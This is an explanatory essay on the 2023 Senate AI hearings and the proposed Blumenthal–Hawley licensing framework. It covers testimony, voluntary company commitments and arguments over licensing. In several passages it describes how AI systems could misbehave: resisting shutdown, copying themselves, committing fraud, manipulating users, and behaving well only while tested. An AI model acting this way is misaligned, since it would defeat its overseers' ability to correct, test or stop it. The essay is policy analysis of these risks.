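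Some skeptics say it would be better to stop the sale of dangerous materials. Amodei supports requiring companies that sell custom DNA to screen their orders. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled a test order containing a dangerous sequence. This is evidence of a security gap that is unrelated to AI. The gap makes better AI advice more worrying, but it also shows that Congress could reduce the risk without regulating AI.

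The safeguards depend on the companies' goodwill. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are separate programs that check for dangerous material and block it. In some models, they account for nearly 5% of running costs. Amodei writes that some competitors have classifiers, others don't, and no company is required to keep them. He worries that companies will drop them to save money.

Even so, Amodei now asks for less than he did in 2023, when he told the Senate that models should have to pass tests before release. In the essay, he proposes starting with transparency requirements and adding narrower laws once the risks are clearer, although he thinks the time for a law on biological weapons "may be approaching soon". Altman had also backed away from requiring government approval, but for a different reason than Amodei, who wants to avoid heavy-handed rules that cause unintended harm.

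### Losing control of a capable system

An AI system could also cause a catastrophe that nobody intended. Bengio gave the fullest argument for this in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023).

Bengio started by distinguishing an AI system's goals from its competence, since researchers can make a system better at achieving goals without making the goals any better. Goals are also hard to write down. Bengio compared them to a contract, which can't cover every circumstance, so one party can follow its letter and still defeat its purpose. Getting an AI system to do what its designers meant is called the alignment problem, and Bengio said nobody had solved it.

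Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running, so a capable system may work out that it must stop people from turning it off, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. People usually close a loophole only after someone has exploited it. With a powerful enough system, the first exploit might do irreparable harm, and Bengio thought people might get only a few chances to get it right.

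Bengio considered whether software could do physical damage by imagining a superhuman system with an internet connection and a bank account. He thought it was hard to give strong guarantees that such a system could not copy itself to other computers, make money by fraud, or pay people to do things for it.

This puts the burden of proof on the people who think AI is safe. If you grant that the system is superhuman, it's difficult to disagree with him. Stronger objections question whether such a system is coming soon, or whether it would resist being turned off. Bengio's statement addresses these questions with reasoning and a comparison to the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but it cites no experiment in which a system had resisted. He thought AI might match people on most cognitive tasks within a few years or a couple of decades.

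He then listed four things that determine how much harm an AI system can do and suggested ways for governments to limit each.

| Factor | What it means | Examples of what governments could do |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Who can use or alter a powerful system, and under what duties | License people and companies; restrict who can get advanced models and their code |
| Misalignment | How far the system's goals differ from what people intend | Require independent audits; ban powerful systems that are not convincingly safe |
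| Raw intellectual power | The system's algorithms, computing and data | Register models above a compute threshold; keep track of training data |
| Scope of actions | What the system can affect, directly or through people | Limit its access to the internet and to specialized tools |

Bengio treated all four as conditions for major harm, so a government that can't solve the alignment problem can still reduce the risk by controlling access or keeping a system off the internet. He also wanted strict rules or bans on very advanced systems trained by methods known to produce unplanned goals, until clear evidence showed they were safe. He named reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Russell described it in his statement as the last stage in ChatGPT's training, so a broad version of that rule would have affected the whole industry.

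Because no regulation is perfect, Bengio also called for research into defenses against AI systems that have escaped control or that criminals are using. He wanted several highly secure laboratories in different countries, run by independent and ideally nonprofit organizations, with governments overseeing them jointly. He wanted more than one laboratory partly because nobody knew which approach would work. He also told Blumenthal that a democracy might stop being one, which would be dangerous if it were the only country working on superhuman AI. He suggested starting with the G7 or the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, and keeping some of the work classified.

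Bengio said that by his calculations, good regulation could make a rogue AI about 100 times less likely to appear. He didn't explain the calculation, and I would not put much weight on the number.

Russell described a similar problem from the designer's side. Engineers normally give a machine a fixed objective and let it find the best way to achieve it. If they specify the objective badly, they get what they asked for and regret it, like King Midas. His example was social media, where he said companies told algorithms to maximize clicks and the algorithms learned to manipulate users and polarize societies. He stated this as fact at the hearing. In his written statement he was more careful, saying that theory and simulations suggest it but that the companies' secrecy has prevented the large experiments that would test it.

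Russell thought the problem was worse with language models because nobody knows what their objectives are. They learn to imitate human writing, and people write to persuade, sell or win someone over, so a model may pick up such aims. He cited a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot repeatedly told a *New York Times* journalist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. This fits the theory, but a chatbot could also produce such text by continuing in the direction the conversation was already going, without any lasting goal.

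Russell admitted that nobody could write a legal test that would ban only the systems that threaten human existence. He instead proposed basic rules that would forbid any system to copy itself, break into other computers, help terrorists make biological weapons or defame real people, though he warned that a system could follow them all and still be dangerous. The government would take any system that broke one of these rules off the market until its developer could show that it would never do so again. Developers would also have to build in a way to shut down a system and all its copies, and use it if the system began to copy itself.

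Russell expected the threat of removal to change how companies spend their money. He told Blumenthal that about $10 billion a month was going into companies trying to build human-level AI, and that no government agency could match this. (The figure in his written statement, $20 billion in three months, is nearer $7 billion a month.) But a company that might lose its product would have a strong reason to spend some of its money on understanding how it worked. He thought developers could not excuse themselves by saying the rules were too hard to meet.

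The rules would have been very strict in 2023. Russell's statement lists false accusations that ChatGPT had made against real people, so the ban on defamation alone could have taken ChatGPT off the market. Removal is also a poor remedy for the worst cases because it comes after the violation. It can't undo an attack, and it may not reach a system that has already spread to other computers. Amodei wanted tests to catch dangers before release, with recalls if the tests proved wrong. Blumenthal, drawing on his years as attorney general, said consumers often ignored recalls, so there had to be "a cop on the AI beat".

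Russell's most ambitious idea was aimed at people who ignore the law. Computers now run almost any program not identified as harmful. He wanted new hardware that would run only programs with proof that they were safe. Only a few factories can make the most advanced chips, so criminals would find it very hard to build their own. He called the change "a huge lift for governments, industry, and users".

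### Hawley and the power of a few companies

Hawley described a different fear, that of AI in the hands of "one or two or three corporations that are basically governments unto themselves". He said these were largely the same companies that had dominated social media, and that Congress had talked about them for years without passing anything meaningful.

Hawley first asked who owned Anthropic. Amodei said he thought Google's stake was in the "low double digits" and agreed that press reports of a $300 million investment for at least 10% sounded broadly correct. He said that Google had no board seats and that the relationship was mainly about computing hardware. Hawley asked if Google planned to build Claude into its search engine. Amodei said that wasn't happening at present and that he couldn't speak to the future.

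Amodei explained that Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of principles, which include not generating misinformation. Hawley asked if they also told the model "not to help massive companies make a profit". He argued that what counts as ethical depends on who controls the technology, and that a company selling advertisements might consider it ethical to hold people's attention by any means. This is a fair objection to relying on a developer's principles, because even a model that follows them will serve whoever writes them.

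Hawley also raised a newspaper report about workers in Kenya who had screened violent and sexual material for ChatGPT. They earned an average of $1.46 to $3.74 an hour, and some said the work had traumatized them. When Amodei recommended securing the supply chain, Hawley asked what would happen if China invaded Taiwan, which makes a large share of advanced chips. He wanted the United States to separate its supply chain from China's as quickly as possible.

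The two senators' press releases emphasized different parts of the hearing. *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, from Senator Blumenthal's office, has a section on "Autonomous & Rogue AI" and reports the discussion of countermeasures. *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from Senator Hawley's office, mentions large technology companies' role in smaller AI firms, supply chains and jobs moving abroad. It gives Hawley's priorities as "workers, kids, consumers, and national security" and doesn't mention rogue AI.

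The concentration of power in a few companies isn't a catastrophic risk in itself, because people remain in charge, even if they are the wrong people. But it complicates the remedies for the other dangers, because restricting the most powerful models to a few trusted organizations makes those organizations more powerful. Bengio saw this problem and proposed that a substantial share of licensed organizations should have a duty to spread the benefits, through public funding or a public-interest mission. Open models would spread power more widely, but they remove the controls that Amodei described, and both senators were uneasy about open models.

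Amodei later came closer to Hawley's view. His 2026 essay lists AI companies among the groups that might misuse AI to seize power, after the Chinese government, democracies with advanced AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centers. He found it "somewhat awkward" to say this as the head of an AI company.

### The White House commitments

Four days before the hearing, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test new models, share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft, reward outsiders who reported flaws, help people recognize AI-generated images and audio, publish reports on what their models could do, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

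Blumenthal praised the agreement as a sign that such measures were achievable and would not stifle innovation. He also called the commitments "unspecific and unenforceable" and pointed out that on some of the most serious issues the companies had promised only to pay attention.

He was right about the wording. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agree to design a testing program that gives "significant attention" to biological risks and to models that might copy themselves. They do not agree to hold back a model that does badly, so a company could find a serious danger and release the model anyway without breaking this promise. The commitments about particular models applied only to those more powerful than anything already released, which left out GPT-4 and Claude 2. The White House called the agreement a first step and said that new laws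 would be necessary.

Two years later, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assessed how well companies had kept their commitments. By then, nine more had signed. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13%.

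The companies did particularly badly on protecting their models from theft, the danger Amodei's first recommendation addressed. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. But these scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. Most of the commitments did not require them to publish anything, and there are good reasons to keep some security measures secret. Wang and colleagues also found that nobody had set up a way to monitor the commitments. So Blumenthal's complaint holds up even if every company did more than it disclosed, because the public had no reliable way to tell.

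### What Blumenthal took from the testimony

Blumenthal had been wary of a new agency in May, but by July he had concluded that "some kind of regulatory agency" was necessary. He wanted it to fund research into countermeasures as well as write and enforce rules. He compared this to the government's role in making cars safer, and said the agency should sometimes fund the equivalent of air bags and seat belts.

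The idea closely resembles Bengio's, but Blumenthal put the work inside a national regulator that could cooperate with allies. Bengio wanted independent laboratories in several countries so that no one government would control it. Blumenthal's version would be easier for Congress to create, but it offers less protection against a government misusing what it learns, which was Bengio's concern.

Blumenthal also asked whether AI companies should have to report serious failures, as airlines do. All three witnesses nodded, and Amodei said he didn't think such a requirement would hold back innovation. AI companies had no such duty in 2023, and no agency existed to receive the reports.

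Blumenthal went further than his witnesses on the timing of superhuman AI. He said they all agreed it was "perhaps just a couple of years away", and described a system that might decide on its own to create a pandemic virus or poison Washington's water supply. But Amodei's two-to-three-year forecast was about people misusing AI. He expected the dangers of truly autonomous systems to come later, though perhaps not much later. Bengio reminded Blumenthal that superhuman AI might take a couple of decades, and Russell wrote in his statement that several conceptual breakthroughs were still missing and that nobody could easily predict when they would come.

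Blumenthal grouped extinction with other dangers of AI. In his opening remarks, he said the dangers were "not just extinction but loss of jobs", and he again called job loss potentially one of the worst nightmares. His first question was about threats to the 2024 election, because elections focus Congress's attention. Grouping the dangers together may win support from senators who doubt that AI could end humanity but worry about unemployment or deepfakes. It is less helpful for designing a law, because a regulator with a limited budget would have to decide which danger to work on first.

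## What the Blumenthal–Hawley framework would license and who would oversee it

Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework on September 8, 2023, four days before the third hearing. Blumenthal called the framework a milestone, according to Inside Privacy, a blog from the law firm Covington.

The framework has five parts, and the one on licensing is a single paragraph. The senators wanted Congress to license AI developers through an independent oversight body, make AI companies legally liable for harm, restrict exports to adversaries, require transparency, and protect consumers and children.

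### Who would have to register

The version of the framework published by Senator Blumenthal's office would require companies to register if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition.

The framework combines two proposals from the May hearing. Altman proposed licensing models according to their capabilities, while IBM's Christina Montgomery proposed rules for dangerous uses. Covering both makes sense because nobody can list in advance everything people will do with a general-purpose model, and a much simpler model can still do serious harm, for example if a facial recognition model matches the wrong face and the police arrest an innocent person.

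The senators defined neither group. They did not say how sophisticated a model must be to qualify, and they set no compute threshold, although Altman had told Ossoff that compute was the easiest way to set the limit. A company with a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 could not tell from the text whether it would have to register.

*Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, welcomed the plan but argued that a bill would need specific criteria. The center proposed several thresholds and wanted the oversight body to adjust them as algorithms became more efficient, much as Altman had suggested.

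The center also wanted a fast-track exemption for models that clearly pose no catastrophic risk, such as those for fraud detection or self-driving vehicles. Self-driving cars can still kill people, however, and the exemption would probably also cover facial recognition, which the senators gave as an example of a high-risk use. The center was concerned mainly with catastrophes, while Blumenthal and Hawley wanted the same license to address more ordinary harms as well.

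### The four conditions

To get a license, a developer would have to maintain programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and reporting of adverse incidents. The senators did not define these terms, but the terms have fairly settled meanings in the industry.

Risk management means identifying what could go wrong, judging how likely and serious it is, and deciding what to do about it. In *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, his written testimony as president of Microsoft, Smith (2023) suggested building on a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Pre-deployment testing means looking for dangerous or unreliable behavior before customers get the model. Data governance covers where training data comes from, whether it is accurate and who may use it. Incident reporting means telling the authority when something goes wrong.

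All four licensing conditions concern how a company works, and none sets a standard for the model itself. A developer that found during testing that its new model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus would still meet the testing condition, because it has a testing program. The senators did not write that a model must pass its tests or that a bad result should delay its release. Amodei had asked for such a rule in July. The White House's voluntary commitments also lacked one.

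The framework's licensing conditions did not include protecting models from theft, which was part of Amodei's first recommendation. The Center for AI Policy wanted the licensing body to review each developer's information security. It also wanted developers to submit analyses of whether their models could write malware, design biological weapons, copy themselves or deceive people strategically.

### Registration or a license

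Blumenthal and Hawley called for a "licensing regime" in a heading of their framework, but the sentence stating companies' duty only requires them "to register". Unlike licensing, registration would not let the oversight body stop a company from operating.

The rest of the paragraph favors the stricter reading. The senators made licenses conditional on the four programs and wanted the oversight body to audit "companies seeking licenses". Such audits would have little point if the body could not reject applicants. The Center for AI Policy understood that companies would have to apply for and receive a license. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2023) likewise told its clients in *Oversight of AI: How Lawmakers Plan to Implement the Bipartisan Framework* that companies would have to register and then pursue a license.

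Even so, the senators left out most of what makes a license effective, and nearly all of their wording would also fit a system that only required registration. They gave no grounds for refusing or withdrawing a license and no penalty for operating without one. They mentioned enforcement by the oversight body in the part on liability, but didn't specify whether this meant a fine, a court order or something else.

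They also did not settle whether a license would cover a company or a model. The phrase "companies seeking licenses" suggests a company license, in which case OpenAI would qualify once and then submit information about each new model. If every model needed its own license, OpenAI would have to wait for approval before deploying each one. It is also unclear when a company would need a license. "Companies developing" such models might need one before training starts, but testing is the only check with a stated time, and it must happen before deployment.

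Taken literally, the power to audit companies "seeking" licenses would end once a company had one. This is probably loose drafting, but if the wording survived into a bill, a licensed company's lawyers could use it to contest an audit.

Some vagueness is normal in a statement of principles, but CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, pointed out that Congress would have to define safety, responsibility and harm before anyone could license AI companies properly. An official cannot decide whether an applicant has managed its risks well enough without knowing which risks count and how much is acceptable.

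### Four cases

A startup with a dozen employees might sell facial recognition to shops so they can spot known shoplifters. If it built the model itself, it would have to register and have the same four programs as OpenAI, because the senators made no exception for small companies. If it bought the model, the developer would have to register instead, and might not know how the startup was using it. The startup would still face the framework's rules for companies that deploy AI, such as telling people when AI is making decisions about them.

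The framework also calls facial recognition a high-risk situation, which is odd because it is a technology with many uses. The same model might be used to unlock a phone or to identify a suspect, and a mistake that is only a nuisance in the first case could put someone in jail in the second. The senators gave no rule for telling these uses apart.

A university lab that downloads an open model and trains it further on virus research would probably not have to register, because the duty falls on companies and a university is not normally a company. A business doing the same might argue that it was adapting a model, not developing one. The original developer would have to register, but it could not test a version it had never seen.

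At the hearing, Smith described a similar problem in which an academic builds an open model that does four things well instead of 10,000, needs far fewer chips than GPT-4, and could help someone create the next pandemic virus. He called this one of the hard questions for a licensing regime. Congress could extend the duty to universities, but many harmless research projects would then need four compliance programs. If a lab had already published a dangerous model, withdrawing its license would not remove the copies from other people's computers.

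A company that trains a model as powerful as GPT-4 and uses it only to write its own software would have to register, because it is developing a sophisticated general-purpose model. But if it never planned to release the model, it is hard to say when its pre-deployment tests would be due. Congress could solve this by counting internal use as deployment. If Congress required a license only for release, the company would not need one, even though thieves could still steal the model and the model could still act on the company's network in ways the company didn't intend. A business that only pays for access to someone else's model would not have to register, because it isn't developing one.

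The senators did not mention foreign developers. Congress can require foreign companies to get permission before selling in the United States, as it already does with foreign drug makers. An AI regulator could therefore bar Baidu, the Chinese company behind the Ernie chatbot, from offering an unlicensed model to American customers. But the regulator could not inspect Baidu's offices in Beijing without cooperation, and it would struggle to stop Americans from downloading a model a foreign lab had put online. The framework's export rules would not help because they cover what leaves the country.

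Smith offered two partial remedies. Countries with similar goals could accept each other's safety decisions, just as an airliner can fly from Brussels to New York without being refitted. Companies that rent out computing power could be required to check who their customers are, as banks do. These checks would cover foreign developers who train or run their models in American data centers, but not those who use their own data centers.

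### The oversight body

Besides handling licenses, the oversight body would run a public database of information about AI models, including reports of serious incidents. CSET suggested building on its work with the existing AI Incident Database. That database relies largely on news reports and other public accounts, so it misses failures that companies keep quiet. Requiring companies to report incidents would capture some of these. But the senators did not define an adverse incident, so it is unclear whether companies would have to report near misses, which aviation regulators collect to learn how to prevent fatal accidents. For example, if a model tried to copy itself during a test and engineers stopped it, the developer might decide it had nothing to report because nobody was harmed.

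The body would also monitor technological developments and the economic effects of AI, including those on employment. It could report job losses but would have no power to act on them. Blumenthal told the hearing that the framework did not deal directly with mass unemployment. Near the end, he said it "very much focuses on treatment of workers" and on more training, but its text mentions employment only briefly and does not mention training. It also omits the research into countermeasures that in July he had wanted a regulator to fund.

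The senators were more definite about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the companies it regulates. They wanted strong conflict-of-interest rules for staff, partly to address the revolving door between regulators and industry. An official who hopes to work for an AI company may be reluctant to refuse it a license. But many of the people who can test advanced AI already work for AI companies or own shares in them, so strict rules would shrink the pool of candidates. Blumenthal had warned in May that companies would "run circles" around a regulator without enough scientists.

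State attorneys general might share the power to enforce the law, as a safeguard against a weak federal regulator. Blumenthal and Hawley had both held that office, but they wrote only that Congress should consider the idea. If the federal body did nothing about a dangerous product, a state such as Connecticut could act on its own. Companies would then face up to 50 other enforcers, who might interpret the same license conditions differently.

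Two existing regulators mentioned at the hearing make a useful comparison: the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, and the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law.

| | FAA | FEC | Proposed AI oversight body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Part of the Transportation Department, under one administrator with a five-year term | Six commissioners, at most three from one party | "Independent", with no details of who appoints or removes its leaders |
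| Funding | Mostly taxes on air travel and fuel, which Congress must still approve for spending | Yearly funding from Congress | Not stated |
| Power to refuse | Can refuse to certify an aircraft design and can ground planes | Cannot block a campaign or advertisement in advance; can seek fines afterward | Implied by the word "licensing", but not stated |

The FEC has more formal independence than the FAA but much less power. It needs four votes for most important decisions, so commissioners from one party can block action by voting together. For all but a few weeks between September 2019 and December 2020, it had too few members to act. Blumenthal complained at the hearing that the FEC was often "a lot less than fully effective", and said an AI regulator would need strong enforcement authority, enough resources and the will to act. The framework calls for an independent regulator but doesn't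 provide for any of these in detail.

A regulator with the power to refuse approval can still fail, as the FAA did with Boeing's 737 MAX. Blumenthal cited the plane as an example of American leadership because airlines around the world looked to the United States to approve the redesign after two crashes killed 346 people. But the FAA had also approved the original design, and it had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. China and the European Union grounded the plane before the United States did. An AI regulator that relied on developers to test their own models could make the same mistake, even if Congress gave it broad powers.

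The senators did not say whether the oversight body should be a new agency or part of an existing one. In their 2025 evaluation bill, they chose the Department of Energy.

### The September 12 hearing

All three witnesses saw some role for licensing, but they disagreed about what it should cover. Smith came closest to endorsing the senators' plan. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he said a license was "indispensable" in certain high-risk scenarios but not enough for every problem. He did not want one agency to handle everything. He thought the Food and Drug Administration, for example, should keep approving medicines and would have to learn to assess AI itself.

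In his written testimony, Smith supported licenses for developers of highly capable models and said that most other models, such as those that only translate text, needed no new law. He thought licensed developers might have to notify the government before large training runs, look for dangerous capabilities and pass several checkpoints. He went beyond the framework by proposing licenses for the data centers that run these models. Operators would have to meet cybersecurity and physical security standards.

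Microsoft was one of the world's largest operators of such data centers, so it could expect to meet those standards more easily than most companies. Smith himself warned at the hearing against making a license so hard to get that only a few big companies could qualify.

Smith and the senators used "safety brakes" to mean different things. Smith meant a way to shut down an AI system that controls something like the power grid, and he compared it to the brake that catches an elevator when its cable breaks. He praised the framework for recognizing this need. But in the framework, the phrase appears under consumer protection, and the examples are telling people when AI makes decisions about them and letting them ask for a human review. Those measures would help someone refused a loan, but they would not stop a runaway system.

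Jon Ossoff did the most to expose the gaps in the plan. He asked Smith whether the license would cover training a model, selling access to it, or buying and using it. Smith said it should mostly be a license to deploy. Ossoff then asked whether Microsoft would need one to put a GPT model into Office, or whether the model would need one before its developer could offer it to Microsoft.

Smith said it was more the latter, and compared the model to a new Boeing plane, which the FAA must certify before United Airlines can fly it. He imagined a future GPT-12 going through a similar approval process before deployment. Earlier that afternoon, he had compared the same plan to a driver's license, which covers the driver rather than the car. The two comparisons would require quite different laws, but the framework's text is consistent with both.

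In *Testimony of Bill Dally, Chief Scientist and Head of Research, NVIDIA*, Dally (2023) argued that AI services in high-risk fields should require licenses, as driving, flying, practicing medicine and running a bank already do. He wanted the thousands of startups working on AI to face the same regulation as any other business.

At the hearing, he told Ossoff that the rules should depend on what happens if a model goes wrong. A model that chooses a medical procedure could kill a patient, but one that controls a building's temperature might only waste power. This approach works well for products with one purpose but is less helpful for a general-purpose model, which could do both jobs and thousands of others.

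Dally recognized part of this problem in his written testimony, which said that future frontier models might have unexpected capabilities that are hard to detect, and that nobody should release them before they are safe. But he didn't count the ChatGPT of the time as one of these models, because millions of users had already explored what it could do. The senators had named GPT-4, which ChatGPT's paying customers were already using, as their example of a model to license. Dally and the senators could therefore both call for care with frontier models while disagreeing about whether any existed yet.

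He also doubted that a government could control the making of models, because even a very large one would fit on a USB drive and developers who could not train models in the United States would do it elsewhere. He thought the law could effectively regulate only use and deployment. This is a serious objection to licensing before training, but it is weaker for the largest models, which are much easier to copy than to make because training them took thousands of specialized chips.

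Dally called the idea of an uncontrollable artificial general intelligence "science fiction". He argued that an AI system could affect only what people connected it to, so they could keep control by putting a person between the system and any serious harm. Blumenthal replied that "science fiction has a way of coming true". Dally's argument depends on companies being careful about what they connect. Auto-GPT, which Marcus had warned about in May, already had access to the internet, and in 2026, two of OpenAI's agents went rogue.

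Hartzog (2023), a law professor at Boston University, made the most demanding case in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*. He said that AI policy had so far come largely from industry, through approaches such as transparency, ethical principles and efforts to reduce bias. He called these and audits "half-measures" and urged Congress to go beyond them. He thought they were necessary, but said companies had learned to turn them into box-checking that left profitable and harmful practices unchanged. At the hearing, he defined a half-measure as something that creates the illusion of doing enough without disrupting the business model that caused the problem.

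By that standard, the framework's four conditions look a lot like half-measures, because a company could maintain all four programs, file the reports and carry on as before. Hartzog did not criticize the framework this way, and he praised the senators for bringing many tools to the problem. He supported licensing because it could make companies justify a product before entering the market, instead of leaving the public to show afterward that it had caused harm. For that to work, the oversight body would need a clear standard for granting licenses and the power to refuse them. The senators left out the standard and only implied the power to refuse.

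Hartzog also wanted to ban some uses of AI, including emotion recognition, predictive policing and unconstrained facial recognition. He argued that a more accurate face-recognition system could be more dangerous because it would be more useful to anyone who wanted to watch or control people. This is a strong objection to licensing facial recognition. Testing would show how often a system makes mistakes, but Hartzog's worst case is a government using a highly accurate system to track its critics.

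Hartzog also wanted companies to owe people duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality, as doctors and lawyers do. He thought a new federal agency could coordinate the work, and he asked for more money and staff for the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency. When Senator Ossoff asked how anyone could police small models that people copy onto their own devices, Hartzog warned against trying to do it perfectly. He said that would take more surveillance than the country had ever seen, and he didn't think it would succeed.

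The plan offered little protection while it was only a proposal, as Hawley showed in an exchange with Smith. He asked Smith to keep children off Microsoft's chatbot, and Smith said he was not asking for trust: "That's why you have a licensing obligation." Hawley answered that there wasn't one. John Kennedy was more doubtful about the whole project. He said the Senate was "not nearly ready" to write a bill that looked as if somebody had designed it on purpose, and he expected "baby steps". He and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, had a bill under which consumers would learn when content came from AI and who owned the system.

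### Disclosure and exports

Blumenthal and Hawley wanted developers to disclose essential information about their models' training data, accuracy, limitations and safety, and to give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate them. People would have a right to know when they were dealing with AI, and companies would have to watermark deepfakes or label them by other technical means. The witnesses broadly agreed, with some reservations. Smith thought written text was harder to label than video, because someone who uses AI for a first draft may rewrite it and make it their own. Hartzog said disclosure does little for people who have no power to act on what they learn.

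The export provisions were more contentious. The senators wanted to use export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models, chips and related equipment from China, Russia, other adversaries and countries that grossly violate human rights. Blumenthal compared this to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States had begun restricting sales of some high-performance chips to China in October 2022, and he worried that Chinese users could get around such rules by renting computing power from American cloud companies. Because anyone in China can download a model that Meta posts online, a strict ban on transferring advanced models could also end open releases, a possibility the senators did not address.

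Dally objected to the nuclear comparison, saying that no country controls a "chokepoint" in AI. He argued that customers who could not buy American chips would buy others, programmers would write their software for those chips, and the United States would lose its lead. He represented a company that sells chips, and his written testimony acknowledged that American products might be the cheapest to run or the easiest to use. If so, losing them would still slow a rival down. After the hearing, in a written answer to Hawley in *Questions for the Record*, Dally (2023) asked for policies that keep markets worldwide open to American companies.

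As a compromise, Smith suggested that Nvidia could sell chips to countries that worried Washington but were not outright adversaries, for use in a licensed data center where the operator would check its customers and block certain uses. He rejected the argument that a company may as well make a sale because someone else will. If Microsoft lost business by refusing to let people use its technology to abuse others' rights, he said, that was "the best reason in the world to lose some business". Earlier, when Hawley pressed him on whether Microsoft should close its research centers in China, Smith said he did not think closing them would accomplish what Hawley wanted.

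## The arguments for and against licensing AI developers

The case for licensing AI developers depends on four claims: that some models could do irreversible harm, that tests can find the danger before release, that there are few enough developers for a government to supervise, and that a public authority would make better safety decisions than the developers do. Critics dispute all four and also warn that licensing would help China overtake the United States.

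*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out the case for licensing two months after Altman endorsed a license in the Senate. The paper had 24 authors, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which would probably have needed licenses. Anderljung and colleagues were more cautious than Blumenthal and Hawley. They thought licensing made sense only for the riskiest AI work, where other rules looked inadequate, and they did not think any model then in use was dangerous enough to need it. Two months after the paper appeared, the senators gave GPT-4 as an example of a model to license.

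### Harm that nobody can repair

Anderljung and colleagues wanted licensing for cases where lawsuits, fines and recalls would come too late, such as when a model lets an amateur make a biological weapon, helps carry out catastrophic cyberattacks or escapes human control by deceiving people.

Regulators have often learned from disasters. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) traces this history for medicines. A 1906 law let federal officials remove a bad drug only after it went on sale. Congress added review before sale in 1938, after a toxic medicine killed about 100 people, and in 1962 it began requiring proof that drugs work. Carpenter and Ezell think AI regulation could also develop by trial and error, but they admit that the worst AI risks might leave no good chance to try again.

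In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha and colleagues (2024) question whether AI is what makes harms such as biological attacks possible, since someone planning one can already use a search engine or a public library. They suggest that governments might do better to restrict access to the materials, and point to poorly regulated laboratories as a source of the danger.

Anderljung and colleagues would accept part of this objection, because they would call an ability dangerous only if it made harm significantly more likely. Anthropic's trials with Claude 4 models have since weakened the objection, at least for written plans. The objection was never a good answer to the risk of cyberattacks, which don't require restricted materials.

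Irreparable harm is a poor reason to license facial recognition, another of the framework's examples, because someone wrongly arrested can sue for compensation. Hartzog's objections may justify restricting facial recognition, but they don't obviously justify requiring the same license.

### Finding the danger before release

Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to test models for dangerous abilities, but they spent much of their paper explaining why the tests might miss them. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly with more computing power and data, but a particular skill can appear suddenly. Researchers dispute how real these jumps are. A general-purpose model can also attempt so many tasks that nobody can test them all.

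A model's abilities can also grow after release. Users found that telling a language model to reason step by step made it much better at solving problems, and customers can train a model further or connect it to other software. A regulator might therefore test a model competently, approve it, and learn a year later that users had found a way to make it dangerous.

Guha and colleagues compare testing AI models with crash-testing cars, which works because engineers know how cars crash and can imitate it. Researchers call general-purpose models "taskless" because developers don't build them for any particular use, so it is hard to say what a realistic test would be. Developers also update their models often, sometimes to fix faults. Requiring a new license for every update would delay those fixes, but if no update needed one, a company could get approval for one model and end up selling something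 quite different.

Testers also tend to look for dangers they have already thought of. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which didn't include a large enough fall in house prices. They also cite research suggesting that advanced models might learn to behave well during tests and differently afterward.

### The comparison with medicines

Gary Marcus recommended the Food and Drug Administration as a model in May 2023, and many supporters of licensing have made the same comparison. Carpenter, who has written a history of the agency, examines the comparison in detail with Ezell. They define approval regulation as a system in which the regulator makes a company test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead.

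A drug company tests a new molecule on animals and then, in stages, on people. Even after approving the drug, the regulator can demand more trials, change the warnings on the label or take the drug off the market. Carpenter and Ezell argue that this system works because drugs meet several conditions that AI doesn't clearly meet.

| Condition | Medicines | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| A well-defined product | The company seeks approval for a particular molecule | Developers and customers can alter a model, so it is unclear when it becomes a new product |
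| Known companies | Patents and expensive trials make drug makers easy to identify | The leading developers are well known, but cheaper training could add many more |
| Measurable risks | Researchers know to look for problems such as liver damage, and can count cases in large trials | Some of the worst dangers have never occurred, so nobody can estimate their probability well |
| Visible testing | Companies must register a drug before testing it on people | Developers can test in private, and their records are inconsistent |
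| Visible development and sale | Doctors and insurers make it hard to sell an unapproved drug widely | Data center owners may notice large training runs, but small or foreign ones are easier to hide |

Even drug regulators struggle to enforce everything they ask for. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 26 of 85 promised follow-up studies. An AI regulator that approved a model on condition of further testing could have the same trouble.

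The risk of theft also strengthens the case for licensing. A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused and harms nobody, but someone might steal a dangerous AI model that its developer decided not to release and do harm with it. Anderljung and colleagues therefore thought developers might need a license to train the most dangerous models, as well as one to release them.

Such licensing has precedents outside medicine. Americans who build experimental aircraft need special certification before flying them. Laboratories that keep certain dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government, follow handling rules and accept inspections. An AI developer's license might likewise require good protection against theft and a risk assessment before each large training run.

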